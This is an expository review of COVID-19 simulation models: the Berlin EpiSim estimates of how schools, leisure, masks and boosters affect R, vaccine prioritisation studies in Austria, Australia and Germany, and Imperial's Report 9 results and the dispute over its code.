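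Moving leisure back indoors raises R by 0.84, to 1.72. Reopening schools adds only 0.15. Leisure and home together contribute 1.48, so even if a government closed everything else in winter, R would stay above 1 until people also cut back their social lives.

According to the table, reopening schools and day care in the summer regime would raise R from 0.88 to 1.05, yet Berlin reopened both without an immediate surge. Contact tracing, which the table leaves out, could explain the difference. In a run from November 2020 without contact tracing, Müller and colleagues found that simulated infections began to grow as early as June, but the run left Θ unchanged and probably overstates the effect.

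The ranking of activities largely follows from the team's inputs. Hours multiplied by contact intensity gave 15.4 for leisure and 2.7 for work, a ratio of 5.7, close to the ratio of 6.1 between their simulated contributions. The leisure intensity was the most doubtful of these inputs. If a quarter of leisure buildings were old and poorly ventilated, rather than the assumed half, leisure would contribute about 0.57. The team would then have to raise Θ to restore the original growth. After that, leisure would still rank first, but by a much smaller margin, with contributions of roughly 0.72 for leisure, 0.55 for home and 0.19 for schools.

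Universities contribute more to transmission than schools, although the average resident spends 0.13 hours a day at university and 0.43 at school. Children's lower infectivity and susceptibility explain only part of the difference. Students may also have been overrepresented among the infected, because they meet mostly other students.

### Why half the attendance leaves a quarter of the infections

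When half the people stay away from an activity, its contribution to R falls by much more than half, because a person who stays at home can neither catch the virus there nor bring it there. For work, the contribution drops from 0.17 to 0.04.

If N people attend and k of them are infectious, the expected number of infections is proportional to k × N when risks are small. If only a share α of people attend, αk infectious people meet αN others, and infections fall to α² of their former number. Cutting attendance by a quarter therefore removes 44% of the original infections, cutting it to half removes another 31%, and ending it removes the last 25%. The simulated figures follow this rule closely for work and public transport, and fall somewhat faster for schools, universities and leisure.

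The rule assumes that who attends is a matter of chance. EpiSim draws a different random half every day. Paltra, Bostanci and Nagel (2024), in *The effect of mobility reductions on infection growth is quadratic*, use an open-plan office to show how this works. An infectious worker spends two days there before symptoms start and then stays at home. Suppose this worker would infect eight colleagues in a full office. If everyone tosses a coin each morning, four cases are equally likely:

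- The worker comes in on both days and infects four people.
- The worker comes in on the first day only and infects two.
- The worker comes in on the second day only and infects two.
- The worker stays at home on both days and infects nobody.

The average is two, a quarter of eight.

If the same half always comes in, an infectious worker is either there on both days and infects four people, or is never there and infects nobody. The average is two, as with a daily draw. But everyone infected at the office belongs to the half that attends, so in the next round each of them comes in on both days and infects four people instead of two. If the virus spread only at the office, a fixed half would therefore reduce R to half its original value, not a quarter. People also catch the virus elsewhere, so the real result lies between a half and a quarter. However, a fixed rota protects the half at home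 from all office infections, whereas the daily draw, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, slows the epidemic without breaking any chains of contact.

Real lockdowns often looked more like the fixed case. In the model of Germany in *People Meet People* (Gabler, Raabe and Röhrl, 2020), a lockdown that exempts essential workers leaves about two thirds of the workforce with no contacts at work, while the rest have as many as before. EpiSim's rule would overstate the effect of such a lockdown.

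The second assumption is that those who still attend spread out over the same space. *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 02.10.2020* (Müller, Charlton and colleagues, 2020), one of the Berlin group's regular reports to the federal research ministry, gives an example. Two events have 100 guests each, and one infectious guest infects 20% of the others at the same event, or about 20 people. Cancelling one event or halving both would keep 100 people at home. If one event is cancelled, the infectious guest has an even chance of being at the other, so the average falls to 10 infections. If both are halved and the rooms stay the same, the infectious guest has an even chance of staying at home and otherwise meets only half as many people, so the average falls to 5.

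The group also concluded that crowding at an event matters more than the event's size. An infectious guest among 10 people infects about as many as one among 100 people in a hall ten times as large, because the virus is ten times as concentrated in the smaller room. The group therefore advised the ministry to reduce crowding at large indoor events, for example to a third of their usual density, rather than ban them. This advice depends heavily on the assumption that the virus spreads evenly through the air in a room.

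If each class is split in half and the halves attend school on alternate days, infections there fall to about a quarter. Paltra and colleagues point out that if whole classes take turns instead, infections fall only to a half, because each child still sits with as many classmates as before.

Paltra and colleagues also tested the rule on German data from 15 March to 13 December 2020. They compared the weekly growth in reported cases with the average time spent away from home about two and a half weeks earlier. They estimated the exponent from the data at 1.9, with a standard error of 0.25. This is fairly good evidence that the effect is stronger than proportional, but weaker evidence for an exact square. Linear, quadratic and cubic curves all fitted about equally well, because time outside the home stayed between five and nine hours a day. The team preferred the square mainly because it implies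 no growth when nobody goes out. They concede that people may also wear masks more, or meet outdoors more, in weeks when they go out less, in which case the exponent would include those effects.

In EpiSim, however, the rule applies only to infections outside the home. In *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 27.02.2023*, Nagel, Schütte and Conrad (2023) calculated that when Germans cut their time outside the home to 70% in spring 2020, infection growth fell to 49% of what it would have been. Applying that reduction to the whole 2.26 gives an R of 1.11. But the 0.44 from infections at home does not shrink when people stay in, so the table implies an R of 1.33, which is 0.44 plus 49% of the remaining 1.82.

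Müller and colleagues conclude that governments do far better to restrict every part of life somewhat than to close some sectors completely and leave others open. Their table partly supports this. Halving attendance at everything outside the home brings R down to about 0.8, while closing all leisure and changing nothing else leaves it at 1.22. But halving everything takes away far more of people's time than closing leisure, which makes up about 31% of the hours the average resident spends on activities outside the home. If everyone instead cut all activities by 31%, the square rule would give an R of about 1.3, no better than closing leisure alone. Even cuts are the best policy only if activities are about equally risky per hour, which they are not in EpiSim.

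### Amounts or percentages

Müller and colleagues argue that the effect of such measures should be reported as an amount subtracted from R, rather than as the percentage reduction that most studies report. Closing schools removes the infections that happen in schools and, to a first approximation, leaves those in homes, offices and bars unchanged. It therefore lowers R by about 0.15, however much the other activities contribute. That is a 15% reduction if R is 1 when the schools close, but only 7.5% if R is 2. Applying the 15% figure when R is 2 would predict an R of 1.70 instead of 1.85.

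Estimates of how much each measure lowers R also make it easy to put together a package. If R is 1.2, a government needs measures that together lower it by more than 0.2 to bring it below 1, and it can compare different combinations that would do this.

The effects of measures in different places can be subtracted separately, but for measures in the same place, the fractions of infections that remain must be multiplied. Halving school attendance leaves about a quarter of infections at school and cloth masks leave about a third, so together they leave about a twelfth. Subtracting the two effects separately would put the school's contribution below zero.

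Amounts also change when the virus changes. In April 2021, when the more transmissible Alpha variant had taken over, Kai Nagel, who leads the Berlin group, and his colleague Sebastian Müller gave the German parliament new figures. *Evidenzbasierte Kontaktreduzierung und risikoarme Kontaktsettings* (Nagel and Müller, 2021) put the contribution of fully open schools at 0.2 to 0.3, homes at about 0.5, work at 0.2 to 0.3, and leisure at about 0.6 even though people were going out less than usual. A more infectious variant raises the risk of every contact by roughly the same factor, so percentages carry over to a new variant better than amounts do. Amounts are the better choice when only the other restrictions change.

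On 23 October 2020 the group sent the research ministry a calculator that showed how combinations of measures would change the current R. Against its own advice, it stated most effects as percentages. The accompanying report, *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 23.10.2020* (Müller, Charlton and colleagues, 2020), estimated that requiring masks at workplaces, except in single offices and outdoors, would lower R by about 10%. Masks in lessons, more frequent airing and alternating attendance at school would together lower it by about 3%. The choice between amounts and percentages hardly matters when R is close to 1. In the later table, for example, cloth masks at work lower R by 0.11, which is 10% of an R of 1.1.

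The same report included curfews that applied only to leisure:

| Hours of the leisure curfew | Reduction in R |
|---|---|
| 23:00 to 06:00 | about 3% |
| 21:00 to 06:00 | about 11% |
| 19:00 to 06:00 | about 19% |

A curfew from 23:00 does little because most leisure activities have already ended by then, except on Fridays and Saturdays. If the curfew covered only public venues such as restaurants, the effects would be about half as large. Müller and colleagues concluded that only substantial restrictions on leisure could bring R below 1, ideally along with far more contact tracing.

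### What closing schools was worth

The estimate for schools changed with the assumptions. In October 2020 the group told the ministry that schools were not a strong driver of infections. It assumed that teachers had aired classrooms at least once per lesson since the summer holidays, and noted that masks in class would help more if some classrooms were not being aired that often. Nagel and colleagues later estimated the contribution of schools in autumn 2020, before rapid tests were available, at about 0.1. The October 2021 paper gives 0.15 for schools without any precautions.

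These figures are small compared with 2.26, but R was only slightly above 1 in December 2020, when Germany closed most of its schools. If it was 1.05, removing 0.1 would have been enough to turn a growing epidemic into a shrinking one. Nagel and colleagues therefore call school closure a possible way of getting R below 1, but not the only one. They list three alternatives:

- Employers could have allowed work only from home, in single offices or with FFP2 masks.
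- The government could have banned private visits, as Britain did in early 2021, with exceptions for small households.
- Schools could have taught half of each class in person, with masks, while the other half followed by video, swapping every day.

They add that Germany would have had to adopt at least one of these measures if it had kept its schools open. The table supports the comparison, since cloth masks at work lower R by 0.11, about as much as closing schools does by the later estimate. But they also say the available German data cannot show how much the closures contributed.

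The low figure for schools depends on the team's assumption that children are less infectious and less susceptible. Without that assumption, schools would contribute roughly 0.4 instead of 0.15, and closing them would have more than twice the effect of closing every workplace.

EpiSim's figure also covers only what happens inside the school, whereas ministers were asking about the full effect of closing schools. When schools close, many parents have to stay at home, and the group told the ministry in October 2020 that it expected this to have a considerable further effect. Some statistical studies of the first wave found much larger effects for school closures, and Müller and colleagues think that parents staying at home and a general rise in caution explain part of the difference.

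### What masks were worth

Simple multiplication reproduces almost all of the mask columns without a simulation. With 90% compliance, the factors for cloth masks average 0.64 for shedding and 0.55 for intake, and their product is 0.35. Multiplying each activity's contribution by 0.35 gives 0.06 for work, 0.05 for schools and 0.37 for leisure, compared with 0.06, 0.05 and 0.38 in the simulation. The main exception is the home, where the simulation gives 0.20 and multiplication gives 0.15, probably because people spend so many hours together there that the infection probability levels off and lowering the dose prevents fewer infections.

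The experiment therefore shows what would happen if 90% of people wore masks of a given quality throughout an activity. It provides no evidence that the masks have that quality or that 90% of people would wear them. The team had counts of mask wearers only for public transport, where it estimated in October 2020 that masks cut infections by about 70%. People can't wear masks while eating in a restaurant, so the figure of 0.38 for leisure with cloth masks describes a situation that would rarely occur.

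The values for N95 masks are the least robust. With 90% compliance, they imply a reduction by a factor of 35. Six months before the paper appeared, Nagel and Müller used a factor of only 9 in their advice to parliament, and a factor of 3 for cloth or surgical masks. With a factor of 9, winter leisure would contribute 0.12 instead of 0.03, and schools 0.02 instead of less than 0.01. The practical conclusion barely changes for schools and offices, because their contributions are close to zero with either factor. Müller and colleagues checked their large mask effects several times and attribute them to the assumed filtering values.

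The group repeatedly told the ministry that people should wear masks at their desks as well as on the way to them, because they catch the virus by spending time in shared air. This advice follows from the team's assumption about fine droplets and holds whether a mask reduces exposure by half or by 90%.

### How other German simulations compare

Kaffai and Heiberger (2021), in *Modeling non-pharmaceutical interventions in the COVID-19 pandemic with survey-based simulations*, tested several of the same measures with a model built differently. They copied whole households from a large German survey until they had at least 100,000 agents for each of the German states of Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Hamburg and Saarland. Every hour, each infectious agent meets one randomly chosen person in the same place. They fitted the model to the first 100 days of the spring 2020 wave, then removed one measure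 at a time and averaged 60 runs for each case.

Like EpiSim, Kaffai and Heiberger's model showed that reopening schools, day care or universities alone had a fairly small effect. Working from home mattered a great deal in their model. It had the largest effect in the two smaller states and was second only to household quarantine in Baden-Württemberg and Bavaria. In EpiSim, work matters less than schools, universities and day care combined. The difference probably comes from how the models treat rooms. Kaffai and Heiberger use the same hourly risk everywhere, so long working days count heavily, while EpiSim gives a classroom over seven times the contact intensity of a workplace. The models also disagree about universities, which had the smallest effect of the three kinds of institution in Kaffai and Heiberger's study and the largest in EpiSim. Kaffai and Heiberger's model includes neither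 leisure nor masks, so it can't settle questions about them.

Kaffai and Heiberger also found that reopening all three kinds of institution together caused more infections than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that siblings carry the virus between schools and day care. Their result is compatible with EpiSim's additive effects, because those are changes in R, while Kaffai and Heiberger counted cases over 100 days. Suppose there are 100 infections, R is 0.9 and each of two reopenings adds 0.1. The tenth round then contains 35 infections with both closed, 100 with one open and 259 with both open. One reopening adds 65 infections to that round, and the two together add 224, more than three times as many. Additive changes in R always produce this pattern in case numbers. Siblings may also contribute, but the case totals alone cannot show it.

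The same conversion helps interpret a result that sounds much more dramatic. In *On the Impact of School Closures on COVID-19 Transmission in Germany*, Heger, Akdogan and Schott (2023) simulated the second wave in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and found about 2.5 times as many infections with schools open as with schools closed. Schools there were closed from December, about ten weeks before the simulated wave ended in late February. If R was 0.9 with schools closed and a round of infections took about a week, an R of about 1.07 with schools open would produce 2.5 times as many infections over those ten weeks. If a round took four days, an R of about 1.01 would be enough. This rough calculation implies that open schools added 0.1 to 0.2 to R, close to EpiSim's estimate.

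Heger and colleagues found nearly the same ratio, between 2.4 and 2.7, in 30 versions of their model that all matched the hospital data. They argue that most errors cancel out when the result of one simulation is divided by that of another. That holds for errors that affect both simulations equally, such as unreported cases, but not for errors in how easily children infect one another at school. There are some signs of such an error. The model matched the reported infections among people over 60, but it produced about three times the reported number among people aged 14 to 59, and the gap was much wider for children aged 5 to 14. Health offices may have missed many infected children, who often have no symptoms, or the model may have overestimated infections in classrooms, in which case closing schools had less effect than the ratio suggests.

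## What the simulations said about vaccination

The simulations of closures and masks in 2020 could treat almost everyone as lacking immunity. Once vaccination began that winter, a model also had to track who had received which vaccine, how long ago, and how well it still worked. Governments now wanted to know who should get the first doses, how many people had to be vaccinated before restrictions could end, and whether healthy adults should get a third dose.

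### What vaccination adds to a model

A vaccine can lower R by stopping people from catching the virus and passing it on. It can also protect infected people from severe illness, which doesn't change R. *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 22.10.2021* (Nagel, Schütte and Conrad, 2021) separates the two effects using hypothetical vaccines. If 80% of people take a vaccine that cuts transmission by 70%, each infected person infects 56% fewer people (80% × 70%). A vaccine that prevents 90% of severe cases but no infections leaves the epidemic growing as before, but an epidemic that would have overloaded hospitals twentyfold would overload them only twofold.

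Real vaccines protect against both infection and severe illness, to a degree that depends on the vaccine and the variant. The EpiSim team assumed that mRNA vaccines such as BioNTech's gave 86% protection against infection with Alpha and 70% to 78% against Delta, the variant that dominated in Germany from mid-2021. For vector vaccines such as AstraZeneca's, they assumed 52% against Alpha and 49% against Delta. They assumed that both types gave 91% protection against severe illness with Delta.

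Protection against infection fades. *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 19.11.2021* (Müller, Charlton and colleagues, 2021) put the initial reduction in transmission after two BioNTech doses at a factor of 10, combining a factor of 5 for catching the virus and 2 for passing it on. After 14 weeks these had dropped to 2 and 1.5, a combined factor of 3.

EpiSim at first took such values from look-up tables, but people's histories soon became too varied. With four kinds of vaccination or infection and four such events per person, there are 256 possible sequences, even before counting the time between events. Müller, Paltra and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit modeling of antibody levels for infectious disease simulations*, describe the replacement. Each agent has an antibody level N against each variant, which enters EpiSim's infection formula:

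p = 1 − exp(−Θ · d / (1 + N^β))

Here d is the dose of virus, and β sets how steeply protection rises with the antibody level N. The team fitted β to studies of vaccine effectiveness. At N = 1, antibodies have the same effect as halving the dose. N halves every 60 days, which is at the short end of published estimates, and each further vaccination or infection multiplies it by 15. An agent who starts at N = 8 is down to 1 after 180 days, and a booster then raises N to 15.

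Müller and colleagues compared the result with German antibody surveys from the summer of 2022. In the simulation, 97% of adults had been vaccinated or infected, against 96% in the surveys. That agreement is weak evidence, because the vaccinations in the model came from official statistics. Infections are a harder test: 52% had been infected in the simulation, against 44% in the surveys. Among people over 79, the figures were 50% and 28%. The simulation covered Cologne and the surveys all of Germany, but the gap among the oldest is large, and they are the most likely to need hospital care.

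### Who should get the first doses in Austria

Jahn and colleagues began their study in the summer of 2020, before regulators had approved any vaccine. Their model represents Austria's population with about nine million agents who meet at home, at work, at school and in their free time. The team set the risk of infection per contact so that the model matched the cases detected in March 2020.

A standing panel of 13 experts in fields such as public health, virology, vaccination and ethics, some of them from Austrian health authorities, advised the project. It helped to choose the groups to compare, the period of six months, the size of each batch of vaccine and the outcomes to minimise. The five groups were:

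- people aged 65 and over (1.7 million)
- people aged 45 to 64 (2.7 million)
- people aged 15 to 44 (3.4 million)
- people with conditions that make severe COVID-19 more likely, such as heart disease or diabetes (2.9 million)
- health and care workers (about 218,000)

The last two groups overlap with the others. The team assumed that the vaccine was 70% effective, or 60% for people aged 65 and over. Nobody yet knew whether vaccines would stop transmission, so the team simulated one vaccine that prevented infection and another that prevented only illness.

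To find the best order, Jahn and colleagues gave a first batch, enough for 200,000 people, to each group in turn and chose the group whose vaccination most reduced deaths across the whole population. They repeated the comparison for three further batches of 750,000, each time keeping the earlier choices. They then ran the search again to minimise hospital stays.

Both searches ranked people aged 65 and over first, followed by people with risky conditions, the middle-aged, health workers and younger adults. Giving the first batch to people aged 65 and over reduced deaths and hospital stays three to five times as much as giving it to health workers. After 2.45 million vaccinations, a vaccine that prevented only illness reduced deaths and hospital stays by 35% to 40% compared with no vaccination, but hardly changed confirmed cases. A vaccine that prevented infection reduced deaths and hospital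 stays by 50% to 60% and confirmed cases by 25% to 30%.

Jahn and colleagues wrote that minimising infections might mean vaccinating health workers and younger people with many contacts first, but they left the search for the best order to later work.

The order for deaths and hospital stays is fairly robust. It was the same for both kinds of vaccine and at 100% effectiveness, and most other models the team reviewed also put older people first. However, the step-by-step search never revisits an earlier choice, so it could miss a plan whose benefits appear only once most people with many contacts are immune. Jahn and colleagues cite a study by Matrajt and colleagues in which vaccinating younger people first was better at high coverage, but vaccinating older people first was still better when doses were as scarce as in Austria.

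The result for health workers is less certain. In the model, they had the same contacts and risk as everyone else, which may understate the benefit of vaccinating them. A British study had assumed that their risk was 3.4 times as high, but Austrian data did not confirm this. In any case, starting with health workers made little difference after 2.45 million vaccinations, because the group is small.

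To validate the model, experts judged whether it was plausible, and the modellers debugged it, checked its consistency and compared its results with published literature. None of these checks could test the predicted effect of vaccinating a particular group, because vaccination had not started.

### When Australia could reopen

Australia had kept the virus out so well that most people had never had it. Reopening would therefore increase infections at any level of vaccination, and the government wanted to know what level would keep the increase manageable. On 11 July 2021, 11% of the population had received two doses. Conway and colleagues simulated outbreaks that began when 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of people aged 16 and over had received two doses.

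They linked several calculations, and only two of them follow individuals:

| Part | What it calculates | Agent-based? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of transmission | How far vaccines, restrictions and contact tracing lower R | No |
| Health department's rollout model | Who gets which vaccine and when, given the stock at each vaccination site | Yes |
| Transmission model | Infections by age and vaccination status | Yes |
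| Hospital model | Admissions, occupied beds and deaths | No, it starts from daily counts of people with symptoms |

The calculation began with an R of 6.32 for Delta, which already accounted for light restrictions and cautious behaviour. Contact tracing, testing and quarantine, working as well as they had in Victoria at the height of its 2020 outbreak, would cut that by 43%, to about 3.6. Vaccination would then have to prevent 72% of the remaining infections to bring R below 1. Since even 80% coverage was unlikely to achieve this, the team also simulated continued restrictions.

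Conway and colleagues concluded that vaccination coverage had to reach at least 60%. The government set the target at 70%, based on both this result and a separate analysis of how long the country would spend in lockdown and what that would cost. Reopening with thousands of people already infected led to a larger epidemic at 70% coverage but made little difference at 80%. Stricter measures while coverage rose from 70% to 80% could offset most of the harm of reopening early.

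In these simulations, offering vaccines to all adults at once led to fewer infections, hospital patients and deaths than vaccinating the oldest first. This does not necessarily contradict the Austrian result, because the two studies compared different situations. Jahn and colleagues asked who should get the first doses when there were only enough for less than a third of the population. Conway and colleagues compared ways to raise Australia's coverage to 50% or more, after the country had already given priority to people at high risk for half a year. They also assumed that vaccines reduced transmission, so vaccinating people with many contacts protected older people indirectly.

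Two assumptions made the results more optimistic. The team had too little evidence on Delta's severity, so it combined Delta's transmissibility with Alpha's severity. It also assumed that immunity did not fade, which it considered acceptable over the period simulated. German figures on fading protection, published a few months later, make that doubtful. The team's later simulations of Omicron included fading immunity.

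For the journal article, Conway and colleagues reran the model with estimates of Delta's severity from October 2021, and with vaccine effectiveness raised and lowered by 10%. The differences between the coverage levels stayed much the same. This is a weak test for severity because the hospital model runs last, so a more severe virus produces more patients from the same infections, and 80% coverage will still look better than 60%. But the choice of a threshold depends on how many patients hospitals can treat, and that number did change.

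### First doses and boosters in Germany

In *Einfluss von Impfungen und Kontaktreduktionen auf die dritte Welle der SARS-CoV-2-Pandemie*, Scholz, Waize and colleagues used a different model to compare vaccination priority orders for Germany's spring 2021 wave. The Berlin group mainly studied how fast vaccination would slow the epidemic.

The simulations first indicated that vaccination was too slow. In *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 09.04.2021*, Nagel, Schütte and Conrad (2021) told the research ministry that at least a third of the population needed to be vaccinated to offset Alpha, whose R was 1.5 times as high as that of earlier variants. This calculation (1 − 1/1.5) assumes a perfect vaccine. At 70% effectiveness, the share is about 48%.

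Three weeks later, about 25% of people had received a first dose. Nagel, Schütte and Conrad (2021), in *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 30.04.2021*, multiplied this by an effectiveness of 70% and concluded that vaccination had lowered R by about 17.5%, already a clear effect. Yet in their 2023 review, Nagel and colleagues wrote that vaccination had contributed only a little to ending that wave. They attributed its end mainly to rapid tests, a very warm week before Easter and reduced activity over the holiday.

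The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The 17.5% is for the end of April, when vaccination had only recently sped up and growth in Berlin had already stopped. The sum also assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts, as the group pointed out, but many of the early doses had gone to old people, who probably meet fewer others. A simulation that follows individual contacts should give a better answer than the sum, although the 2023 review gives no figure.

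By October 2021 the question was boosters. Nagel and colleagues simulated a campaign in Cologne starting on 1 November and calculated how much lower R would be a month later:

| People boosted per day | If a booster restores protection against infection to 70% | If it raises protection to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the population | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2% of the population | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The group thought 90% protection at the slower pace most plausible, so boosters would help, but slowly. In *Aktuelle Dynamik und mögliche Maßnahmen*, slides on the health ministry's website, Nagel (2021) estimated that boosting 1% of the population per day would lower R by 0.1 after ten days and 0.15 after twenty, and that the effect would keep growing. Nagel also estimated that admitting only vaccinated or recovered people with a negative test to public leisure venues would lower R by 0.6 after ten days,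 but only by 0.4 after twenty, because immunity would grow anyway.

In November, Müller and colleagues reported that the situation in the model improved markedly once about 30% of the population had received a booster, and that it made no difference to the overall spread whether only vulnerable people got them. They advised the ministry to put speed before precise targeting. But EpiSim was not well suited to detecting such a difference. Its phone data on how much people cut their activities do not distinguish between ages, so the model leaves out any extra caution among older people.

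Nagel and colleagues concluded in 2023 that boosters had contained the Delta wave in states with high vaccination rates, mostly in the north-west, but not in states with low rates such as Saxony and Thuringia. As evidence, they cite lower peak death rates in states with higher coverage. They rule out earlier infections as an alternative explanation because no state had more than 10% of its people already infected when the wave began.

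Lower death rates do not show that boosters broke the wave, because vaccination reduces deaths even if it does not slow the spread. Other measures were also in force. In November 2021 the group expected tests and access rules for leisure and work to bring R below 1 in states with vaccination coverage above 70%, but doubted that they would be enough where coverage was below 60%. The pattern across states fits this expectation well. It is good evidence that coverage mattered, but much weaker evidence that boosters had a separate effect.

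### What to minimise

Suppose that 1,000 doses for people over 80 would prevent 40 infections and four deaths, while the same doses for people in their twenties would prevent 120 infections and one death. The first plan is better for saving lives, and the second for reducing infections. A simulation can estimate these numbers, but people have to decide which aim matters more.

In the Austrian study, the modellers and their panel chose deaths and hospital stays as the outcomes to minimise. Jahn and colleagues also gave reasons to vaccinate health workers early that have little to do with either total. These workers accept a higher risk on behalf of others, and hospitals cannot function without them. Austria's plan began with care home residents, clinical staff and people over 85. Jahn and colleagues describe the plan as in line with their results, although health workers came fourth in the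 order that minimised deaths in their model.

The Australian threshold involved a similar choice. In their commentary *Transparent transmission models for informing public health policy*, Larsen and Kraay (2024) praise the work of Conway and colleagues but object that it never specifies how much transmission or how many deaths would have been acceptable. Readers therefore cannot tell from the epidemic curves why a 70% threshold was better than 60%. Part of the reason is the cost of lockdowns, which the epidemic model did not include. Larsen and Kraay want governments to tell modellers their targets in advance, though they concede that policymakers may set unrealistic ones.

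Nagel and colleagues recommended boosters for everyone who had received their second dose at least five months earlier, mainly to slow the spread rather than to protect the recipient. They set aside possible side effects, which other researchers had cited as a reason for caution with younger, healthy people.

They did discuss the objection that people in poorer countries needed the doses more. They calculated that boosters for half of the 1.3 billion people in the rich countries of the OECD would use 0.32 billion doses, enough to vaccinate 0.16 billion of the 6.5 billion people elsewhere. The correct figures are twice as high, because half of 1.3 billion people would need 0.65 billion doses. That is still enough for only 5% of the people in other countries, so the group was right that giving up boosters would not have freed enough doses for everyone else. But two doses each for 325 million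 people could have protected many of those at highest risk, and a simulation of Cologne leaves out the deaths this would have prevented.

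## The British model behind Report 9: results, code checks and uncertainty

Ferguson and colleagues had about ten weeks of data on the virus, most of it from China, when they published Report 9, whereas the modellers who advised Australia and Germany on vaccination in 2021 had more than a year of data. The University of Cambridge later described their model as arguably the most talked-about computational model of the pandemic. Much of the discussion was hostile, and critics attacked the quality of the code as well as the conclusions. Within a year, three outside teams had run the code.

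### Inputs chosen in March 2020

Report 9 compares deaths and demand for intensive care under different policies in a simulated Great Britain and a simulated United States. The team changed the policy while keeping the virus the same. The results depend on how much each policy reduces contact between people and on what the team assumed about the virus.

From Chinese cases, the team estimated that 0.9% of infected people in Great Britain would die, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%, and that 4.4% would need a hospital bed. Early reports from Britain, China and Italy suggested that 30% of hospital patients would need intensive care, and clinicians expected half of those to die. On these figures, 0.66% of infected people would die in intensive care (4.4% × 30% × 50%), nearly three quarters of all expected deaths. The team also assumed that everyone who needed a bed would get one. If nobody who needed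 intensive care had got a bed and all of them had died, the death rate would have been about 1.6%.

Infectiousness varied widely in the model, so a few people caused many of the infections, and people with symptoms were 50% more infectious than people without. Two thirds of cases had symptoms clear enough for the person to stay at home within a day, and the team assumed 70% of them would. Isolating the sick would therefore reach only about 47% of cases.

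Neil Ferguson, who led the group, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 2 June 2020 that the public had complied with the measures more than modellers had expected, and that Britain had been much more heavily affected in early March than his group had thought (*The science of Covid-19*, 2020). The first error made the simulated measures look too weak, and the second made the epidemic look less advanced than it was.

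### Deaths and intensive care under each strategy

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths with no action at all. In that scenario, 81% of the population catches the virus, and daily deaths peak after about three months. Patients fill all the intensive-care beds as early as the second week of April, and demand for beds eventually reaches more than 30 times the supply.

The estimated death toll hardly depends on the details of the simulation. Great Britain has about 65 million people, and if 81% of them are infected and 0.9% of those infected die, there are about 470,000 deaths. A simple compartmental model with an R of 2.4 infects about 88% of the population, which gives about 515,000 deaths at the same death rate. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) used a separate model based on age groups and estimated 250,000 to 470,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic. A programming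 error is therefore unlikely to explain the estimate of half a million deaths. A wrong death rate is a more serious possibility, because halving the rate halves the deaths.

Ferguson and colleagues compared two kinds of strategy. *Mitigation* slows the epidemic without stopping it, so that fewer people are ill at once and immunity builds up in the population. *Suppression* pushes R below 1 and keeps case numbers low until a vaccine arrives. The team simulated mitigation as a single three-month period of measures, with an extra month of distancing for people over 70. They simulated suppression over two years, with distancing and school closures starting when intensive-care units diagnosed a set number of new cases in a week and stopping when weekly cases fell to a quarter of that number. Isolation of the sick and quarantine of their households stayed in force throughout.

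The table gives results for an R of 2.4 and a trigger of 100 intensive-care cases:

| Measures | Duration | Deaths | Peak intensive-care beds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Schools and universities closed | 3 months | 501,000 | 156,000 |
| Isolation of the sick | 3 months | 421,000 | 122,000 |
| Isolation and household quarantine | 3 months | 349,000 | 85,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine, distancing by everyone | 3 months | 443,000 | 123,000 |
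| Isolation, quarantine, distancing by over-70s | 3 months (over-70s: 4) | 258,000 | 60,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities closed | 3 months (over-70s: 4) | 363,000 | 57,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine, distancing by everyone | 2 years, on and off | 87,000 | 11,000 |
| Isolation, distancing by everyone, schools and universities closed | 2 years, on and off | 19,000 | 2,000 |
| All four | 2 years, on and off | 13,000 | 1,800 |

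The best mitigation package halves deaths and cuts peak demand for intensive care by two thirds. But the remaining 60,000 patients would still need twelve times the 5,000 or so intensive-care beds that Britain could find in an emergency. (The text of the paper gives at least eight times, based on a more optimistic estimate of how many patients need intensive care.) Ferguson and colleagues explained that planners had assumed half this demand until a few days earlier. Even that would have been six times the number of beds, so the conclusion that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals did not depend on the late correction.

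Isolation, quarantine and distancing by everyone appear twice in the table, with 443,000 deaths if the measures last three months and 87,000 if the government repeats them for two years. In the shorter version, the virus returns when the measures end, since most people still have no immunity.

In these runs, how early a government acts affects deaths more than the exact value of R does. With all four measures and an R of 2.4, raising the trigger from 60 to 400 intensive-care cases a week increases deaths from 8,700 to 39,000. Raising R from 2.0 to 2.6, with the trigger at 100, increases them from 8,300 to 16,000.

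Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They expected it to last until a vaccine was available, which could take 18 months or more, with distancing in force for at least two thirds of that time. They were not certain that suppression would work for that long, and they did not consider its economic or ethical implications. Rice and colleagues point out that Report 9 did not simulate the lockdown that Britain adopted a week later. Its strictest package cut contacts at work by only a quarter.

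### The dispute over the code

CovidSim grew out of an influenza model that Ferguson's group published in 2005 and 2006, and by 2020 it had about 15,000 lines of code. Imperial published Report 9 without the code. In April 2020 it released a version on GitHub that programmers had cleaned up with help from Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society modelling initiative. Imperial had still not released the original code when Rice and colleagues published their study that October.

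The code drew fierce criticism, and Boland and Zolfagharifard (2020) collected the main charges in *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts*, published in the *Sunday Telegraph* on 17 May. David Richards, the founder of the software company WANdisco, told them that a business would fire anyone who wrote such code. On the same page, he and his colleague Konstantin Boudnik wrote that one file held 15,000 lines, where good practice would have 500 separate files, and that the program would probably give different results on different computers. In another *Telegraph* article, Ridley, a science writer, and Davis, a Conservative MP, quoted four experienced modellers, one of whom called the code "quite possibly the worst production code I have ever seen".

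Some of these charges were wrong. Richards and Boudnik believed that the model was written in Fortran, which they considered obsolete. The released program was mostly in C, although John Carmack, a video game developer who had helped clean it up, said parts of it looked machine-translated from Fortran. Boudnik also criticized Ferguson for earlier predictions, including one of up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, though he admitted he did not know whether the same code had produced them. The swine flu figure was an upper limit, so a lower death toll does not prove it wrong.

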